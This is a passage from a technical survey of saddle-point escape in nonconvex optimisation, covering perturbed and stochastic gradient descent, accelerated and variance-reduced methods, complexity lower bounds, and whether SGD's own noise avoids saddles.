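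The saddles give the slower progress. The loss can fall by at most f(x₀) − f* in total, so if every perturbation succeeds, PGD can continue in this way for at most about

100ι⁴ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²

steps. The total in the theorem, T = 400ι⁴ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε², is four times as large, which normally leaves plenty of room for an unfinished wait at either end of the run. PGD must therefore visit an ε-second-order stationary point within T steps.

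Only this step requires the loss to have a finite lower bound. Without one, the decreases could continue forever.

The count is also valid only if no perturbation lands in a stuck region. Each random vector is independent of everything before it, so the same bound on the chance of failure applies to every perturbation. The probability of at least one failure is at most the sum of these bounds. Jin and colleagues multiply the bound for one perturbation by T and choose ι so that the result is at most δ. In the worked example, this gives 2.5 × 10¹⁴ × 3.3 × 10⁻¹⁷, or about 0.008, below δ = 0.01.

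Multiplying by T overcounts the perturbations, because PGD adds at most one every 890 steps in that example. *Hessian-guided Perturbed Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Escaping Saddle Points* (2025) uses a tighter count for a method that moves a probability distribution instead of a single point. It divides the total decrease available by the decrease required per perturbation to get the maximum number of perturbations, m. It then allows each perturbation a failure probability of ζ/m, so the total failure probability is at most ζ.

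The 2019 theorem for the simplified algorithm also states that at least half of the points PGD visits are ε-second-order stationary, but there is a gap in its proof. The proof applies the escape result to every perturbation and concludes that PGD adds at most T/(4W) of them. But PGD also perturbs at points that are already ε-second-order stationary, where the loss need not fall. If it starts at a local minimum, for example, it adds a perturbation about every W steps, or roughly T/W in total. This example contradicts that step of the proof but not the theorem, since every point PGD visits may still be ε-second-order stationary. The gap doesn't affect the count above, which ends at the first ε-second-order stationary point.

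### Noise at every step

The full proof for Gaussian noise avoids this gap by counting only the waits that begin at a saddle. The two-run argument has to change because noise now enters at every step. Jin and colleagues start both runs from the same saddle and give them identical noise in every direction perpendicular to v, but opposite noise along v. The difference between the runs starts at zero, then the noise along v makes it positive or negative, and the curvature amplifies it.

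With probability at least about 2/3, the difference between the two runs becomes too large for both to stay near the saddle, so at least one escapes. Each run is equally likely to escape, because a Gaussian is symmetric and reversing the noise along v does not change its distribution. A single run therefore escapes with probability at least about 1/3. If it does not escape, the loss almost certainly rises by no more than a tenth of the decrease that counts as an escape. So each wait lowers the loss on average, and over many waits the total decrease is reliable enough for the same kind of count.

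The 2015 proof also handles noise at every step, but it tracks the expected loss. Ge and colleagues take the quadratic approximation of f near the saddle and run the method on both functions with the same noise. They can calculate the expected loss of the quadratic run exactly, and they show that the two runs stay close for long enough. The later proofs instead compare two runs on the same function.

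Let σ² be the variance of the noise in each direction. In the quadratic model, noise has opposite effects on the expected loss in upward and downward directions. In a direction of upward curvature, it keeps pushing the iterate up the slope while GD pulls it back, which adds at most ησ²/2 to the expected loss. In the direction v, GD amplifies the noise, and after t steps this has lowered the expected loss by

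(γη²σ²/2) · Σ_{τ<t} (1 + ηγ)^{2τ}.

There may be d − 1 upward directions, which together can add (d − 1)ησ²/2. Ge and colleagues choose the number of steps so that the sum reaches d/(ηγ), at which point the downward direction contributes a decrease of dησ²/2. This leaves a net decrease of at least ησ²/2. Because the sum grows exponentially, this takes only of order log(d)/(ηγ) steps, so the escape time is again logarithmic in d.

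The polynomial dependence on d comes from how small the net decrease is. If the only noise is the added random vector of length one, its variance in each direction is σ² = 1/d, so the net decrease is η/(2d). The iterate moves a distance of order √η, so by the cubic Taylor bound the quadratic approximation can be wrong by order η^{3/2}. Keeping this error below η/(2d) requires η to be at most of order 1/d². Since the number of steps in the theorem grows as 1/η², it grows as d⁴. This rough calculation omits other factors that the 2015 theorem does not state explicitly, but it agrees with the power of at least four that Jin and colleagues report.

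Part of this dependence on d seems to come from the proof rather than the algorithm. Waiting until the sum is twice as large would take only about 0.35/(ηγ) more steps, but it would raise the net decrease in the quadratic model to about η/2, which doesn't shrink as d grows. The 2019 proof similarly benefits from waiting slightly longer. It follows the runs until growth along v must have carried one of them a distance S from the saddle, and S and F depend on d only through ι.

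Ge and colleagues assume that |f(x)| ≤ B everywhere because the proof tracks the expected loss. On rare runs the quadratic approximation fails, and without a limit on the loss, those runs could raise the average by any amount. The proof then shows that the method comes close to a local minimum within order 1/η² steps, but only with probability at least one half. Repeating the argument log(1/ζ) times reduces the probability of failure to about ζ. A separate argument shows that the noise is unlikely to push the iterate away again before the run ends.

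## Stochastic gradients, faster methods and lower bounds

PGD needs the exact gradient at every step, which for a training loss means going through the whole training set. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from a few randomly chosen examples instead. Each step takes much less computation, but the estimate contains an error.

### The guarantee for perturbed SGD

Write g(x; θ) for the estimate at x, where θ stands for the random choice of examples. Jin and colleagues assume that its average over θ is ∇f(x) and that long errors are rare. The probability that the error g(x; θ) − ∇f(x) is longer than t must be at most 2exp(−t²/(2σ²)), so an error longer than 4σ has a probability below 0.0007. The errors may have no component along the direction of negative curvature, so perturbed SGD (PSGD) adds Gaussian noise ξ of typical length r, as PGD does:

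x_{t+1} = x_t − η(g(x_t; θ_t) + ξ_t).

If f has an ℓ-Lipschitz gradient and a ρ-Lipschitz Hessian, PSGD visits an ε-second-order stationary point at least once within

Õ((ℓ(f(x₀) − f*)/ε²) · N)

steps, with probability at least 1 − δ, where

N = 1 + min{σ²/ε² + ℓ̃²/(ℓ√(ρε)), σ²d/ε²}.

Up to logarithmic factors, the step size is 1/(ℓN) and the noise length r is ε√N. The new constant ℓ̃ is a Lipschitz constant for the individual estimates, meaning that ‖g(u; θ) − g(v; θ)‖ ≤ ℓ̃‖u − v‖ for every θ. If no such constant exists, ℓ̃ is infinite and the second entry in the minimum applies. With exact gradients, σ = 0, so N = 1 and the theorem reduces to the one for PGD.

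When σ = ℓ = ℓ̃ = ρ = 1, ε = 0.01 and d = 10⁶, N is 1 + 10,000 + 10, or about 10⁴, with Lipschitz estimates and about 10¹⁰ without them. If f(x₀) − f* is also 1, the theorem's bound is 10⁸ steps with Lipschitz estimates and 10¹⁴ without them, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The corresponding multiplier for SGD to reach an ε-first-order stationary point is 1 + σ²/ε². With Lipschitz estimates and a small ε, avoiding strict saddles therefore adds only logarithmic factors. The required size of ε depends on ℓ̃, which can be much larger than ℓ because sharp features of individual examples may cancel in the average. With ℓ̃ = 100 in the example, N rises to 110,001.

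### Why Lipschitz estimates remove a factor of d

Suppose each estimate is the gradient of a sampled loss. The Lipschitz condition keeps the eigenvalues of every sampled Hessian between −ℓ̃ and ℓ̃, so the average of T sampled Hessians gives the true curvature in any given direction with an error of order ℓ̃/√T. Distinguishing a true curvature of −√(ρε) from zero then takes about ℓ̃²/(ρε) samples, which is 100 in the example.

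The same number follows from the multiplier N. With step size 1/(ℓN), a displacement along a direction of curvature −√(ρε) grows by a constant factor in about ℓN/√(ρε) steps. If N is at least ℓ̃²/(ℓ√(ρε)), this growth takes at least ℓ̃²/(ρε) steps, which is enough to average out the errors in curvature.

Without the condition, a small gradient error can accompany a very large curvature error. Suppose each sampled loss in one variable is f(x) plus or minus σ sin(Kx)/K, with equal probability. The gradient error never exceeds σ, but the curvature error can reach σK. With σ = 1 and K = 1,000, averaging the curvature error down to a given size takes a million times as many samples as with K = 1.

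PSGD compensates for this by adding more noise. The noise radius r is then about σ√d, so the noise along any single direction is as large as the whole sampling error. With Lipschitz estimates, r is only about σ, or σ/√d along each direction. Noise that is √d times larger needs a step size d times smaller, which produces the factor of d in the bound.

A mini-batch averages m gradient estimates at each step, which divides the minimum in the formula for N by m. In the example with Lipschitz estimates, m = 100 cuts the bound from 10⁸ steps to about 10⁶, with the same total number of sampled gradients. With m = 10,000, the bound falls to about 20,000 steps, but the total number of gradients doubles. With m = 1,000,000, the bound is still 10,000 steps, and the total is 100 times that for single samples. Batches up to about size N therefore save time on hardware that can process the examples in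 parallel.

### Larger steps and an average

The rate of ε⁻⁴ comes from the step size. When the gradient has length ε, a step lowers the loss by about ηε², but the sampling error can raise it by about ℓη²σ²/2. For the decrease to exceed the increase, η must be of order ε², so each step lowers the loss by only about ε⁴.

Several researchers had conjectured that nothing better was possible for second-order stationary points. Fang, Lin and Zhang (2019), in *Sharp Analysis for Nonconvex SGD Escaping from Saddle Points*, disproved this with a method that uses larger steps, of order ε^{1.5}:

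1. Mark the current point as the centre of a ball of radius B, where B is of order √ε, and run SGD.
2. If SGD leaves the ball within K steps, where K is of order ε⁻², mark the current point as the new centre and start counting again.
3. If it stays in the ball for all K steps, stop and return the average of those K points.

The method watches the distance instead of the loss because estimating the loss accurately would take about ε⁻² samples each time.

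The gradient at the average point is small for three reasons. The K steps add up to a displacement of at most B, so the mean of the stochastic gradients is at most B/(ηK). The sampling errors in that mean largely cancel, leaving about σ/√K. The Hessian changes little inside the ball, so the gradient at the average point differs from the average gradient by at most about ρB². All three quantities are of order ε. If the curvature were below −√(ρε), SGD would almost certainly have left the ball.

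Each departure from the ball lowers the loss by about B²/(ηK), or ε^{1.5}. This is the same relation between distance and decrease as in "improve or localize". There can be at most order ε^{−1.5} departures, each after at most ε⁻² steps, so the total is order ε^{−3.5} steps.

The proof needs Lipschitz estimates, and the sampling error must land in any given thin set with probability at most 1/4. A set is thin if, for some direction v, no two of its points differ by σ/(4√d) or more purely along v. Gaussian errors satisfy the probability condition, and the user can always ensure it by adding Gaussian noise.

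### Reusing samples

Variance reduction lowers the sampling error by estimating how the gradient changes instead of estimating it afresh. If v_{t−1} is a good estimate of the gradient at x_{t−1}, then

v_t = v_{t−1} + g(x_t; θ) − g(x_{t−1}; θ)

is a good estimate at x_t, provided that both new terms use the same sample θ. With ℓ̃ = 1 and a step of length 0.001, the difference between the two terms has an error of at most 0.002, whereas a fresh estimate has an error of about σ. The small errors build up, so the method periodically replaces v with an average over a large batch.

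A rough count with σ = ℓ = ℓ̃ = 1 gives the rate. Let each step have length ε and use q samples to estimate the gradient difference. The squared error grows by about ε²/q per step, so it stays below ε² for q steps. One cycle then uses ε⁻² samples for the large batch and q² for the rest, which are equal when q = 1/ε. The method therefore uses about 2/ε samples per step. Reaching a small gradient takes on the order of ε⁻² steps, so the total is on the order of ε⁻³ samples. Fang and colleagues cite a method of this kind, SPIDER-SFO⁺, that reaches second-order stationary points at this rate.

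Sometimes the user cannot query the same sample at two points, for example when each sample is a passing measurement. In *Second-Order Information in Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization*, Arjevani, Foster and colleagues (2020) instead estimate the change in the gradient from x_{t−1} to x_t by adding up Hessian-vector products along the line between them. Each product multiplies a sampled Hessian by one vector, and often takes about as much computation as a gradient. To reach slope ε and curvature −γ, the method needs on the order of ε⁻³ + ε⁻²γ⁻² + γ⁻⁵ queries, which is of order ε⁻³ when γ = √(ρε).

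Jin and colleagues doubt that practitioners will adopt the ε⁻³ methods, because each consists of nested loops with several settings to tune.

### Momentum with negative-curvature steps

With exact gradients, momentum reduces the rate from ε⁻² to ε^{−1.75}. The perturbed accelerated method of *Accelerated Gradient Descent Escapes Saddle Points Faster than Gradient Descent* keeps a velocity v_t, the last change in x, and computes the gradient at a point further along:

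y_t = x_t + βv_t

x_{t+1} = y_t − η∇f(y_t),

with β slightly below 1. It adds random perturbations by the same rule as the simplified form of PGD.

Momentum speeds up growth near a saddle. Suppose the curvature is −γ with ηγ = 0.01. Plain GD multiplies the displacement by 1.01 per step and takes 70 steps to double it. With momentum β = 0.9, the multiplier settles at about 1.067, and doubling takes 11 steps. In general, momentum can reduce a growth time of ℓ/√(ρε) steps to about the square root of that number, a speedup of about √(ℓ/√(ρε)). Dividing the PGD bound by this speedup gives ℓ^{1/2}ρ^{1/4}(f(x₀) − f*)/ε^{7/4}, up to logarithms.

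The difficulty for the proof is that momentum can carry the iterate uphill, so the loss need not fall at every step. The proof tracks an energy instead, f(x_t) + ‖v_t‖²/(2η), which is the loss plus a term for the velocity. This energy can rise only where the loss is strongly nonconvex between x_t and y_t. The method tests for that by checking whether

f(x_t) ≤ f(y_t) + ∇f(y_t)·(x_t − y_t) − (γ/2)‖x_t − y_t‖².

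If so, the curvature along the line between the two points is −γ or lower somewhere. The method then resets the velocity to zero and does one of two things:

- If the velocity was at least some threshold s, it leaves x where it is. The energy falls by at least s²/(2η).
- If the velocity was smaller, it moves a distance s forwards or backwards along the velocity, whichever gives the lower loss.

Thus two gradient-method points reveal the negative curvature, and no Hessian is necessary.

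Earlier methods with this rate all included a check that erases or limits the momentum. Hermant and colleagues removed this check by drawing a random waiting time before each step, which determines how strongly the momentum acts. Their ε^{−7/4} rate covers only first-order stationarity and holds on average, excluding a small fraction of unlucky runs. For small enough ε, the constant in front of ℓ^{1/2}ρ^{1/4}(f(x₀) − f*)/ε^{7/4} is about 56, compared with 2,234 in the best earlier bound. But with ℓ = ρ = f(x₀) − f* = 1, the new bound is below plain GD's 2/ε² only when ε is less than about 1.6 × 10⁻⁶.

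He and Jiang (2026) achieve this first-order rate without momentum in *Gradient Descent Achieves O(ε^{-7/4}) Convergence*, using plain GD with steps of varying size. One of their schedules has six steps of 1/ℓ, 2/ℓ, 1.17/ℓ, 1/ℓ, 6.83/ℓ and 1/ℓ, which total 13/ℓ, compared with 6/ℓ for six steps of 1/ℓ. Where the curvature is 0.75ℓ, the long step multiplies the displacement by −4.1, but this overshoot is harmless because the four steps before it have already shrunk the displacement more than 250-fold.

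In longer schedules, the sizes of about m steps add up to order m²/ℓ. The changing Hessian limits m to about (ℓ²/(ρε))^{1/4}, and the method shortens steps when the gradients are large so that it doesn't travel too far. Reducing the number of steps by a factor of m turns ε⁻² into ε^{−7/4}. He and Jiang developed the schedule with the AI model GPT-6.2 Astra and provide a computer-checked proof. Their method does not avoid saddles, and if it starts at one, it returns that point.

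### Rates compared

The table shows how the complexity of reaching an ε-second-order stationary point scales with ε, omitting logarithms and all constants except d. The figure for the 2015 method is the one Fang and colleagues report.

| Method | Each query returns | Conditions besides ℓ and ρ | Rate | At ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ge and colleagues, 2015 | Stochastic gradient | Bounded loss and error | (power of d) × ε⁻⁸ | (power of d) × 10¹⁶ |
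| PSGD | Stochastic gradient | Light-tailed error | dε⁻⁴ | d × 10⁸ |
| PSGD | Stochastic gradient | Light-tailed error, Lipschitz estimates | ε⁻⁴ | 10⁸ |
| Fang and colleagues | Stochastic gradient | Bounded and spread-out error, Lipschitz estimates | ε^{−3.5} | 10⁷ |
| Variance reduction | Stochastic gradients at two points, same sample | Lipschitz estimates | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |
| Variance reduction | Stochastic gradient and Hessian-vector product | Bounded error in the sampled Hessian | ε⁻³ | 10⁶ |
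| PGD | Exact gradient | None | ε⁻² | 10⁴ |
| Perturbed accelerated descent | Exact gradient | None | ε^{−1.75} | 3,162 |
| Nesterov and Polyak | Exact gradient and Hessian | None | ε^{−1.5} | 1,000 |

Some queries take much more computation than others. A large network has a very large Hessian, so the method in the last row does not take the least computation for such a network.

### Lower bounds

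A lower bound is a number of queries that any method using a given kind of query needs on at least one function in the class. The usual construction is a function whose coordinates form a chain. Each query reveals at most the next coordinate, and the gradient stays large until the method has found most of them. Every ε-second-order stationary point is also an ε-first-order stationary point, so a lower bound for finding first-order points also applies to finding second-order points.

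*Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points II* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) gives a lower bound of ε⁻² for methods with exact gradients, assuming only a Lipschitz gradient. Plain GD attains this bound. If the Hessian is also Lipschitz, the paper gives a lower bound of ε^{−12/7} for deterministic methods. That left a gap of 1/28 between the exponents 12/7 and 7/4, which is a factor of about 1.2 at ε = 0.01.

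Two papers closed the gap. *Sharp First-Order Lower Bounds for Higher-Order Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhou, 2026) raised the lower bound for deterministic methods to ε^{−7/4}, using a construction found with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro. That bound did not cover PGD or its accelerated version, which use random numbers. *Matching Lower Bounds for Randomized First-Order Methods in Hessian-Lipschitz Nonconvex Optimization* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended it to every randomised method that succeeds with probability at least 2/3. An AI system carried out nearly all of the research.

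Zhang and colleagues' hard function is a sequence of quadratic problems, and part of each problem stays hidden until the method has nearly solved the one before it. There are about ε^{−3/2} problems, and each takes about ε^{−1/4} queries, for a total of about ε^{−7/4}. Perturbed accelerated descent is therefore optimal in its dependence on ε, up to logarithms, and PGD is not.

These constructions need many dimensions, and the best rate for a fixed d is still open. Zhou cites a gradient-only method that finds first-order stationary points at a rate of d^{1/4}ε^{−13/8}. Ignoring constants, this rate is better than ε^{−7/4} when d is below ε^{−1/2}. That threshold is 10 for ε = 0.01 and 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶.

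Exact Hessians allow a faster rate. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (2017) established the best rates for first-order stationarity when each query returns all derivatives. With a Lipschitz Hessian, the best rate is ε^{−3/2}. In 2020, Arjevani and colleagues proved a lower bound of ε^{−3/2} + γ⁻³ for reaching slope ε and curvature −γ with exact Hessians, and Nesterov and Polyak's method attains it.

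*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) uses sampling noise to make the chain harder to follow, so that each query reveals the next coordinate only with probability of order ε²/σ². The method must find about ε⁻² coordinates, and each takes about σ²/ε² queries, so the total grows as ε⁻⁴. For σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is about 10,000 coordinates with 10,000 queries each. No method can therefore improve on SGD when only the gradient of f is Lipschitz. If the gradient estimates are also Lipschitz on average, the bound falls to ε⁻³, which variance reduction attains.

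For functions with a Lipschitz Hessian, Arjevani and colleagues (2020) prove a lower bound of ε^{−3.5} for methods that use only stochastic gradients and query each sample at one point. Fang and colleagues' method matches this rate, but it also requires Lipschitz gradient estimates. The lower bound does not assume these, so it does not prove that the method is optimal under its own assumptions. For SGD in particular, *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2019) proves a lower bound of only ε⁻³ when the Hessian is Lipschitz.

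With stochastic Hessians, the 2020 lower bound on the number of queries for slope ε and curvature −γ is ε⁻³ + γ⁻⁵. It matches the query count of the Hessian-vector method when γ is at least of order ε^{1/2} or at most of order ε^{2/3}, but not in between. For γ = ε^{0.6}, the method needs ε^{−3.2} queries and the lower bound is ε⁻³, so they differ by a factor of 2.5 at ε = 0.01. None of these lower bounds grows with d, so they leave open whether PSGD's factor of d is necessary without Lipschitz estimates.

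### Using curvature instead of repeated noise

Methods that compute curvature can escape saddles without PGD's repeated perturbations, but some randomness still helps. Dragomir, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A practical randomized trust-region method to escape saddle points in high dimension* that every deterministic method needs a number of queries proportional to d in the worst case, even with Hessian-vector products.

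A version of the running example illustrates why. For a unit vector v, let s = v·x and f(x) = ½‖x‖² − s² + s⁴/4. The origin is a saddle with one downward direction, v. If a deterministic method has used fewer than d vectors in its queries, some v is perpendicular to all of them. For that v, the queries return the same answers as they would for the bowl ½‖x‖², so the method cannot distinguish the saddle from a minimum.

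Dragomir and colleagues modify the trust-region method, which repeatedly minimises a quadratic approximation of f within a ball around the current point. The minimisation uses conjugate gradients, a standard procedure that needs one Hessian-vector product per step. This procedure normally starts from zero, but they start it from a random vector of length about 10⁻⁶. Near a saddle, the procedure amplifies this vector and carries the iterate away. Near a minimum, it corrects for the vector, so the method converges, whereas PGD with constant noise keeps moving. They also add a final gradient step when the procedure reaches the edge of a smaller ball, because otherwise the iterate might leave the saddle along a nearly flat direction.

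With high probability, the number of queries grows only with powers of log d and log(1/ε), far more slowly than any rate in the table. The assumptions are stronger, however. At every stationary point, all Hessian eigenvalues must be at least a fixed distance from zero, and the gradient must be large away from stationary points. The eigenvalue condition excludes curves of minima or saddles, which symmetric losses often have. The bound also depends on the constants in these assumptions, so it doesn't contradict the lower bounds for general smooth functions.

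Mudrik, Kaminer and colleagues (2026), in *Saddle Point Evasion via Curvature-Regularized Gradient Dynamics*, use no noise at all. They add a penalty for negative curvature to the loss,

Φ(x) = f(x) + (β²/2) Σψ(λᵢ(x))²,

where the λᵢ are the Hessian's eigenvalues, β now sets the strength of the penalty, and ψ(λ) is a smooth approximation to the larger of 0 and −λ. They then follow the downhill direction of Φ in continuous time. At a strict saddle of f, the penalty usually still has a nonzero gradient, so the path continues through the saddle. In their numerical examples, every run reached a second-order stationary point, including in cases where GD failed.

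The argument requires λ_min to change at a nonzero rate as x moves away from the saddle. Mudrik and colleagues consider this typical, but it fails in the running example. Near the origin, λ_min is 3y² − 1, whose derivative is zero at y = 0, so the origin is still a stationary point of Φ. The same is true of the origin for any smooth loss with f(−x) = f(x), such as the low-rank factorisation loss. A path that starts at the origin never leaves it without a perturbation.

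The method also lets the user choose how fast Φ falls by scaling the speed of the continuous path, but this does not bound the number of steps a computer must take. Each step needs the eigenvalues of the full Hessian, which take on the order of d³ operations to compute, or 10¹⁸ for a million parameters.

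## Whether the noise already in SGD is enough

Most of the methods with a proven time bound add random vectors to the gradient. People who train neural networks usually run plain SGD instead, where the only noise is the sampling error. In the running example, if this error affects only the x-coordinate, SGD that starts on the x-axis stays there forever, however large the error is.

### Noise in every direction

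The classical results, which go back to Pemantle and Benaïm, exclude this case by assumption. In the version used by Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020) in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, the average of max{0, Z·u}, where Z is the sampling error, must be at least the same constant c > 0 at every point and for every unit vector u. The noise may be stronger in some directions than in others, but it must push noticeably along all of them.

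Under this condition they proved that SGD converges to a strict saddle with probability zero. The proof requires bounded error and an n-th step size proportional to 1/n^p, where 0 < p ≤ 1. The loss must be Lipschitz with a Lipschitz gradient, and further conditions keep the iterates from going to infinity. Earlier theorems, including Pemantle's, required the Hessian at the saddle to have no zero eigenvalues, which excludes curves of saddles. The 2020 theorem covers smooth connected sets of strict saddles, as long as the nonzero eigenvalues stay bounded away from zero along the set.

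Unlike Lee and colleagues' theorem for plain GD, this one holds from any starting point, even exactly at a saddle, because the noise supplies the randomness. It is informative only when the step size shrinks, since SGD with a constant step size and persistent noise doesn't converge to any point. Neither theorem gives a time bound.

The noise condition is hard to satisfy in modern training. With n training examples, the n possible sampling errors sum to zero, so they span at most n − 1 dimensions, and averaging them in a mini-batch doesn't add dimensions. If n ≤ d, some direction therefore receives no noise. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Saddle Avoidance Beyond Unit Excitation and Smoothness*, give the example of vision models with more than ten million parameters trained on ImageNet, a dataset of about a million images. At any given point, roughly nine-tenths or more of the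 dimensions have no sampling noise. The condition also fails near any point where every example has a zero gradient, because the noise vanishes there.

### Noise along the downward direction

To leave a saddle, SGD needs noise only along the direction in which the loss falls. *Escaping Saddles with Stochastic Gradients* (Daneshmand, Kohler and colleagues, 2018) therefore assumes a weaker condition, called correlated negative curvature. Let v be a unit eigenvector for λ_min at the current point, and let g be the stochastic gradient. The condition is that the average of (g·v)² exceeds some constant ν > 0 at every point. At a saddle the average of g is zero, so this average is the variance of the sampling error along v.

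They proved a bound of this type for one family of losses, in which an example z contributes φ(x·z) for some function φ of one variable. Learning to separate two classes with a flat boundary leads to such a loss. Suppose every z has length at most one and |φ''| ≤ c|φ'|, which holds with c = 1 when φ is the sigmoid function. The proof is short:

1. The curvature of the loss along v is the average of φ''(x·z)(z·v)². If this equals λ < 0, then |λ| is at most c times the average of |φ'(x·z)|(z·v)².
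2. Since |z·v| ≤ 1, this is at most c times the average of |φ'(x·z)(z·v)|.
3. The quantity φ'(x·z)(z·v) is the component of the example's gradient along v. The average of its absolute value is at most the square root of its average square.

The average of (g·v)² is therefore at least (λ/c)². In these models, negative curvature can only come from examples that also have a gradient along v. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension. For c = 1 and λ = −0.1, the bound is 0.01, whereas a random vector of length one in a million dimensions has a variance of only 10⁻⁶ along v.

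For neural networks, the evidence is experimental. Daneshmand and colleagues drew 30 random settings of the weights of small, untrained networks for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and computed the Hessian's eigenvectors at each setting. They then scaled single-example gradients and isotropic random vectors to the same length and compared their variance along these eigenvectors. As the networks became wider or deeper, the variance of the isotropic vectors along the direction of most negative curvature fell as 1/d, while that of the gradients stayed roughly constant. The gradients also varied more along directions of stronger curvature.

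These measurements don't show how large the noise is at a saddle. The average gradient is not zero at random weights, so it contributes to the average of (g·v)². The noise could be large at all 30 settings and still vanish at the saddles that SGD reaches later.

Daneshmand and colleagues proved time bounds under their condition for two methods that add no artificial noise. Both bounds require a Lipschitz gradient and Hessian, and a limit on the length of every example's gradient.

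- The first runs GD with exact gradients and takes a single stochastic step whenever the gradient is small. It reaches slope ε and curvature −√ρ·ε^{2/5} in on the order of ε⁻² steps, up to logarithms.
- The second is SGD with a tiny step size of order ε⁵ and an occasional larger step of order ε². It reaches slope ε and curvature −√ρ·ε in on the order of ε⁻¹⁰ steps, up to logarithms.

Neither bound depends on d. But at ε = 0.01, the second bound's ε⁻¹⁰ is 10²⁰, so it improves on PSGD's rate of dε⁻⁴ only when d is above 10¹², although its curvature target is stricter. The bounds also contain 1/ν² and 1/ν⁴ respectively, and ν may depend on ε. In the family of losses above, the proven variance is proportional to λ². At the weakest curvature that each method must detect, ν is of order ε^{4/5} for the first and ε² for the second. Substituting these values turns the first bound's ε⁻² into ε^{−3.6}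 and the second's ε⁻¹⁰ into ε⁻¹⁸.

### When the noise vanishes at the saddle

Suppose that each sample has the loss −(a + ξ)x²/2, where a is a positive constant and ξ is random with mean zero. The average loss is −ax²/2, which has a maximum at x = 0. Every sample has zero gradient there, so the noise vanishes too. One step of SGD is

x_{t+1} = (1 + η(a + ξ_t))x_t.

The average of x_t grows by a factor of 1 + ηa per step, as under GD, but x_t can still shrink in a typical run. The logarithm of |x_t| is a sum of independent terms, so its long-run change per step is the average of log|1 + η(a + ξ)|. If that average is negative, x_t converges to zero. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2021) proved this in *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* and tested it with numbers equivalent to a = 0.5, ξ = ±1.5 and η = 0.8.

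With these values, each step multiplies x by either 0.2 or 2.6, with equal probability. The average factor is 1.4, so after 100 steps the average of x has grown by a factor of about 4 × 10¹⁴. But one step of each kind multiplies x by 0.52 in total, so a run with 50 of each shrinks x by a factor of about 1.6 × 10¹⁴. A run ends further from zero than it started only if at least 63 of its 100 factors are large, which happens with a probability of 0.6 per cent. Those few runs grow so much that they dominate the average. The expected loss therefore falls rapidly although almost every run ends at the maximum, so a theorem that controls only the expected loss doesn't show that a typical run escapes.

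The outcome depends on the step size. The table gives the factor by which |x| typically changes per step.

| η | Typical factor, SGD | Factor, GD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.04 | 1.05 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.40 |
| 1.5 | 1.41 | 1.75 |

SGD escapes the maximum when η is below 0.5 and converges to it when η is between 0.5 and about 1.28. Above that range, SGD moves away again, but only because the steps are unstable, and it would leave a minimum in the same way.

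SGD can be slow even with the best step size. If the samples have curvatures of 1 and −1.1, SGD with the best η up to 1 takes about 610 steps to double x, while GD with η = 1 takes 15. Ziyin and colleagues proved that this delay can be arbitrarily long.

When the steps are small, the average logarithm is roughly ηa − η²s²/2, where s² is the variance of ξ. It is therefore negative, and the typical factor is below 1, when η is above about 2a/s². A mini-batch of m samples divides s² by m. In the example with η = 0.8, averaging two samples raises the typical factor from 0.72 to 1.005, which changes the outcome from shrinkage to growth.

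This is consistent with the earlier theorems. Ge and colleagues assume a bounded error and add noise that doesn't vanish at the saddle. The PSGD theorem for Lipschitz estimates also uses small steps, of at most about √(ρε)/ℓ̃². Since s is at most ℓ̃, and a is at least √(ρε) at the saddles that the theorem must exclude, ηs² is at most about a, which is half the value needed for the noise to trap the iterates at the saddle. The small steps that prevent this kind of trap account for part of the theorem's long running time.

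Ziyin and colleagues also added x⁴/4 to every sample's loss, which gives the average loss two minima at about ±0.71. With η = 0.8, none of their runs settled at either minimum, even though many started near one of them.

They then tried a minimal network with two weights, w₂(w₁z)², on a single input z = 1 whose label is −1 or 2 with equal probability. With η = 0.001, SGD found the global minimum, where the loss is 2.25. With η = 0.1, all 1,000 runs converged to the origin, where the loss is 2.5. The Hessian at the origin is zero, so this saddle isn't strict, and the theorems about strict saddles don't rule out convergence to it. The larger step size was also close to 0.108, above which SGD diverged. Ziyin and colleagues describe their constructions as toy examples far from practice.

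### Collapse to simpler networks

Larger networks do have many places where part of the noise vanishes. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, study invariant sets, which are sets of parameters that SGD can never leave once it has entered them. Two kinds occur in ordinary networks:

- **Vanishing neurons.** Suppose all weights into and out of a neuron are zero, as is its bias, and its activation function is zero at zero. Then every example has zero gradient with respect to those weights, and they stay at zero.
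- **Identical neurons.** If two neurons in a layer have the same incoming and outgoing weights and the same bias, every example changes both in the same way, so they stay identical.

A fully connected network with three layers of weights and 100 neurons in each hidden layer has 200 sets of the first kind and 9,900 of the second. A point in a set of the second kind may be a minimum for the smaller network but a saddle for the full one, where the loss falls if the two identical neurons become different. At that saddle, every example's gradient is zero along the downward direction. The condition of Daneshmand and colleagues therefore fails there, and adding training examples would not change that.

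SGD rarely starts in an invariant set, so what matters is whether nearby iterates move towards it. Chen and colleagues approximate SGD by a process in continuous time. In one dimension, with the invariant set at zero, they define

α = f''(0) + ½D''(0),

where D(x) is half the variance of a single example's gradient noise, multiplied by the step size and divided by the batch size. If α > 0, the set is attractive, meaning that a run that starts close enough to it stays close with high probability. If α < 0, it is not. In the example above, f''(0) = −a and D''(0) = ηs²/m, so α is positive when η/m exceeds 2a/s², the same threshold as before. The noise can therefore outweigh negative curvature, and a larger ratio of step size to batch size lets it outweigh more.

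Chen and colleagues report that trained deep networks contain neurons that have vanished or become copies of one another. They argue that this is often useful, because the resulting smaller network may do better on new data, and they use it to explain why a long early phase with a large step size helps. If they are right, staying near some saddles of the training loss is beneficial, and an algorithm that escaped all of them might produce a worse model.

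### Avoidance without persistent noise

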